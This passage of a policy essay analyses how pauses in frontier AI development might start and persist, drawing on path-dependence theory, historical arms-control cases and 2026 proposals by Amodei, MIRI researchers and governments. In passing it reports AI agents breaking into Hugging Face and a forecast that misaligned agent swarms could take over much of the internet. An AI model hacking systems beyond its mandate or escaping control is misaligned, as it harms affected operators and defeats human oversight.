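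All the main competitors also have to benefit from the research. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Under this assumption, when both countries pause for two years and then resume, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project, and 79% if it can't and the follower finishes too.

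## Whether it matters how the state was reached

Two pauses with identical rules may not last equally long. If both governments chose a pause after a frightening accident, officials will probably treat it differently than if a strong government had forced it on a weaker one. The theory of path dependence explains when such differences grow and when they fade.

### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur set out the main idea in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Each buyer values a technology at

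a + rn

where a is how well it suits that buyer, n is the number of people who already use it, and r is how much each of those users adds to its value. Suppose half the buyers would get 10 more from one technology, the other half would get 10 more from the other, and r is 1. If one technology happens to gain a lead of more than 10 users, even buyers whom the other suits better will choose it, and the other never recovers. If r is zero, an early lead changes nobody's choice.

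The political scientist Paul Pierson applied this to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Institutions are expensive to set up, officials get better at running them, and people make plans that depend on them. Whoever gains power early can also rewrite the rules to keep it. Pierson thinks political mistakes last longer than commercial ones because no competitor drives a bad institution out of business.

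Path dependence in Arthur's sense requires each step to increase the benefit of another step in the same direction, relative to turning back. This is a stronger claim than that history matters, which is true of almost everything. For example, an angry speech might delay the first inspections by a month without making inspection any more or less attractive afterwards.

Restraint may reinforce itself, since inspectors get better at their job and each year without incident gives rivals more confidence in each other. So may racing, since companies that borrow to build data centres need better models to repay their lenders, and one country's secret project gives its rivals a reason to start their own. How a pause began therefore matters most if it changes what the parties gain early on from restraint or racing, whereas cheaper chips weaken any pause.

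### Agreed or imposed

Imposed restraint depends on the enforcer staying strong and willing to act. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000, with no tanks or military aircraft. From the mid-1920s German officers secretly trained pilots, and later tank crews, in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors left in 1927, and Hitler openly rejected the limits in 1935. In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) also found that ceasefires in wars between states were more likely to collapse when outsiders had pressed the two sides to accept them.

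Agreed restraint has a better record partly because governments tend to agree to what they would have done anyway, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* A treaty that required both countries to give up a decisive military advantage would test compliance much more severely than most treaties do.

People can also come to support a rule that was imposed on them. American officials largely drafted Japan's 1947 constitution, which renounces war, and Japan has never amended it, because many voters came to value it. Japanese governments have instead reinterpreted it to allow a large military. An AI pause that one country forced on another would probably face more secret cheating and open defiance than an agreed one, unless people in the weaker country came to want it too. But the stronger country could update it without the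 other's consent, which an agreement would require.

Governments can impose restraint on their own companies much more easily. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies had little choice but to obey. But officials soon restored access to Anthropic's models, so this kind of restraint lasts only as long as officials want it to.

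### Accident or forecast

AI companies have responded faster to accidents than to forecasts. In 2023 an open letter asked developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, and no major company did. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. An accident also gives rival governments evidence that both can see, so each has more reason to think the other is worried.

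The effect of an accident can wear off, however. Fukushima sped up Germany's exit from nuclear power, but leaving nuclear power had long had strong support there. Japan, where the accident happened, had shut down all its reactors by September 2013 but began restarting them under stricter rules in 2015. Without a political movement that already wants restraint, an accident may produce only a temporary halt.

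Rules written after an accident may also be too specific to it. In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which they should make sure that their models do not hack computer systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. A future system that escaped control might do something quite different.

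Forecasts can prompt restraint before anyone is hurt, at least when restraint requires little sacrifice. Scientists predicted in 1974 that the gases in many spray cans would damage the ozone layer, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978. But countries reached a worldwide agreement only in 1987, two years after British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. An AI pause based on a forecast would be especially easy to abandon after several years without serious harm.

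### How capable AI was at the start

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the philosopher David Collingridge, describes a dilemma that applies to the timing of a pause. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on it and changing it is expensive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have been too early. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out long tasks, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk.

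An advantage of pausing early is that hidden projects have further to go before they can build dangerous models. A late pause begins when such models are already running and may have been stolen. Amodei thinks that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over much of the internet. A pause that began then would have to contain existing systems as well as prevent new ones. Companies and armed forces would also rely on advanced AI by then, so more people would want the pause to end.

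### The size of the lead

A large lead lets a country pause alone for longer, but gives it less reason to negotiate. In 1946 the United States, then the only nuclear power, offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

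President Trump's position in September 2026 fits this history. He said that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Amodei puts the lead lower, at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Raschka gives a still smaller figure for the best Chinese open-weight model.

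The American case for a deal gets stronger as the country's real lead over China shrinks, but Trump's decision depends more on his estimate of the lead than on its actual size. China would find it hard to accept a deal that froze a large gap. A deal between near-equals seems easier to reach but more fragile, because either side could get ahead soon after breaking it.

### From one month to many

The most hopeful account of path dependence is *Viatopia* (2026), from the research group Forethought. It defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People in a viatopia would need such things as a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, open debate about values, and institutions that nobody could easily overturn, but they would not need to know what the best future was. A pause might be a step towards a viatopia, but it would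 not be one by itself.

The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a way to get there in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*. He begins with a danger he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who have secured power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure 40 more. They could end up with permanent control without having planned it.

If the leaders have a 90% chance of surviving each term, and each term is twice as long as the last, they have about a 35% chance of lasting ten terms, which is more than 10,000 years. But they would still lose power eventually unless the chance of surviving each term also rose.

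MacAskill thinks people could use the same dynamic for good. The leading country might pause frontier development for one month, which it could do alone without losing its lead. At the end of the month its leaders might decide they needed another, and later a few more, so nobody would have to win an argument for a ten-year pause at the start. Each decision would draw on the latest evidence and on advice from better AI systems than we have now.

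Whether a pause that is renewed monthly can last depends on how each renewal affects the chance of the next. If every renewal has a 10% chance of failing, the pause has only a 9% chance of lasting two years. If the risk starts at 10% but falls by a tenth after each renewal, the chance is 39%, and if it rises by a tenth each time, the chance is practically zero.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that a ruler who gains power has fixed aims and ever more means to achieve them, whereas people who pause may change their minds. A month of reflection could convince them to stop. MacAskill's examples do not rule this out, so the increasing returns would have to come from something else. Governments could create these returns by using the first month to count chips and install monitoring equipment, which would make a second month easier to verify.

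A country can pause alone only while its lead lasts, so one with a three-month lead could renew a one-month pause twice before needing its rivals' agreement.

Another commenter feared that openly describing a short pause as the start of a long one would turn people who like fast progress against both. The commenter did not recommend hiding the possibility, which would be dishonest. A sunset clause might reassure some opponents but would make renewal harder.

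### When a short pause discredits the next

A month-long pause could also fail publicly. A rival might use the time to catch up, or researchers might produce nothing useful, and opponents would cite the failure whenever anyone proposed another pause.

Suppose a long pause has a 20% chance of happening if nobody tries a short one first, and that a successful trial would raise that chance to 40% while a failed one would lower it to 5%. The trial makes a long pause more likely only if it has more than a 43% chance of success. If failure would lower the chance only to 15%, the trial needs just over a 20% chance of success. The case for trying therefore depends as much on how far failure would lower the chance of a long pause as on how likely failure is.

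When the Soviet Union broke the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, it discredited promises that nobody could check, but left room for one that other countries could. President Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the United States should never again offer an uninspected moratorium. Yet in June 1963 he promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not, and two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. No inspectors checked Kennedy's promise either, but other countries could detect atmospheric explosions from far away.

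This is a reason to avoid an unverified AI pause as a first experiment. A pause on training in known data centres, which inspectors could check, would do less harm if it ended early than a pledge to stop all research into better methods. Such a pledge would leave each side free to blame the other for whatever happened next.

### Four routes and the moves between them

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett of MIRI and Scher (2025) compare four routes the world might take. They prefer building an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment needed to halt dangerous AI everywhere, followed by a halt that might last decades. The second route is a US national project, in which the government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development worldwide. The others are light regulation of private companies, much as today, and a standoff in which countries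 threaten to sabotage each other's projects.

| Route | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who already favoured a halt and assumed that each route would work roughly as described. The halt looks less attractive if it is likely to collapse. Barnett and Scher also admit that the halt is not a complete strategy, because it leaves open how development would resume.

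None of the other routes looks stable to them. They expect light regulation to end once AI affects national security. The government may then take over the leading projects or start building an off switch. Either light regulation or a national project could lead to a sabotage standoff if rivals became frightened while security was still weak. Each side would need to remain able to find and stop the other's projects in time, which might take so much cooperation that the standoff would come to resemble an off switch.

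A halt could therefore follow any of the other three, but what governments did first would affect how hard it was to reach. A national project would try to keep rival governments out of its systems, so sabotage would become less effective each year the project ran, and its secrecy would make a later agreement harder to verify. But Barnett and Scher point out that some work, such as measuring what different countries' AI can do and stopping its spread, would serve both a national project and a halt.

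People can support the off switch without agreeing that a halt is necessary. Governments worried about terrorism or war would also want to be able to shut down a dangerous project. Once they had paid for inspectors and chip monitoring, a halt would take less new work, an example of the increasing returns Pierson describes. A government that wanted to abuse its powers to monitor and shut down projects would also have less work to do.

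### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter with more than 1,200 signatures. Simon Willison lists Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence among the signatories. The letter says that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of AI development.

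Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the letter was a request to prepare for coordination, not to slow down yet. Even if Washington granted it in full, governments would have the means to restrain AI but would not yet be restraining it. The result would become an intermediate state only when governments used those means to hold development back. The AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2040* puts the international deal before serious domestic rules, suggested after the letter that it might be good to start with domestic rules. Its *How to pace the US frontier* considers that order, which would give inspectors practice before they had to work in a rival's data centres.

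Amodei went further in September, proposing in an essay that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and limits, and that their governments then seek coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Trump rejected the idea, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

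In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would let regulators block dangerous models, while still calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. If each generation is built with help from the one before, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast AI does the rest of the work. The limit would therefore matter more as AI took over more of the research, although companies might avoid it by making many small improvements in capability.

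Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the rule. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) puts the waiting period at 14 days, which would allow 26 generations a year. The company has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. These measures restrain only one developer, and Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

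For Amodei's plan to become an intermediate state, Congress would have to make the limits binding on every American developer, and China would have to accept comparable ones before its companies caught up. The essay gives no figures for the capability thresholds, so someone would also have to choose them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that audits would have real consequences, since a company could write one safety document for the law and follow another. Critics who want more than a slower pace include Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). That bill aims at an end state, though a later Congress could repeal it.

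The White House accord is weaker than Amodei's proposal. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee, but it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It also doesn't require anyone to stop if a test goes badly. Alaga and Schuett had earlier proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous abilities should pause and tell the others, who would stop similar work until they could continue safely. The accord would need such a rule, backed by penalties, to restrain anyone.

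### The antitrust suit

American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on such a rule by themselves, because an agreement among competitors to hold back their products can be illegal. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement. By November lawyers were publishing advice on the problem, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026). Amodei had already acknowledged in his September essay that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

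A lawsuit can affect which kinds of intermediate state companies are able to create. A ruling for the subscribers would discourage voluntary pacts. That would leave government rules or slowdowns by single companies, which are hard to sustain under competition. A ruling for the companies, or a narrow legal exemption, would let them test a shared pause before Congress acted, but they would still need some way to catch a company that broke it.

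### Talks between governments

At their Washington summit in September, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Chinese state media reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

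These steps limit how governments may use AI but leave companies free to build it as fast as they can. Bessent said the United States must stay ahead, and his government had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump did say afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*).

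An incident channel could still be useful groundwork. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, about six weeks before they signed the test ban. The Cuban missile crisis had made both governments want both agreements, so the hotline did not cause the treaty. But a channel that officials have already used for small incidents would help them settle a false alarm during a pause. To create an intermediate state, the governments sharing the channel would also have to agree on a limit on development and let each other check compliance.

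Britain is trying to bring in more countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: humans stay in control of AI, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and the public benefits. Burnham hopes for agreement at a summit in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*.

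Agreement would need American support, and in September Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also reports that the American AI standards centre receives about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A compact that relied on national experts would therefore first have to pay for more of them in the United States, where the leading companies are.

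None of the four principles sets a limit on speed or capability, but the promise of human control could amount to one if governments took it literally. The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. If developers had to demonstrate control before building such a system, they would have to wait until researchers found better techniques. The compact would become an intermediate state if it required that demonstration, gave inspectors the power to reject it, and bound both the United States and China.
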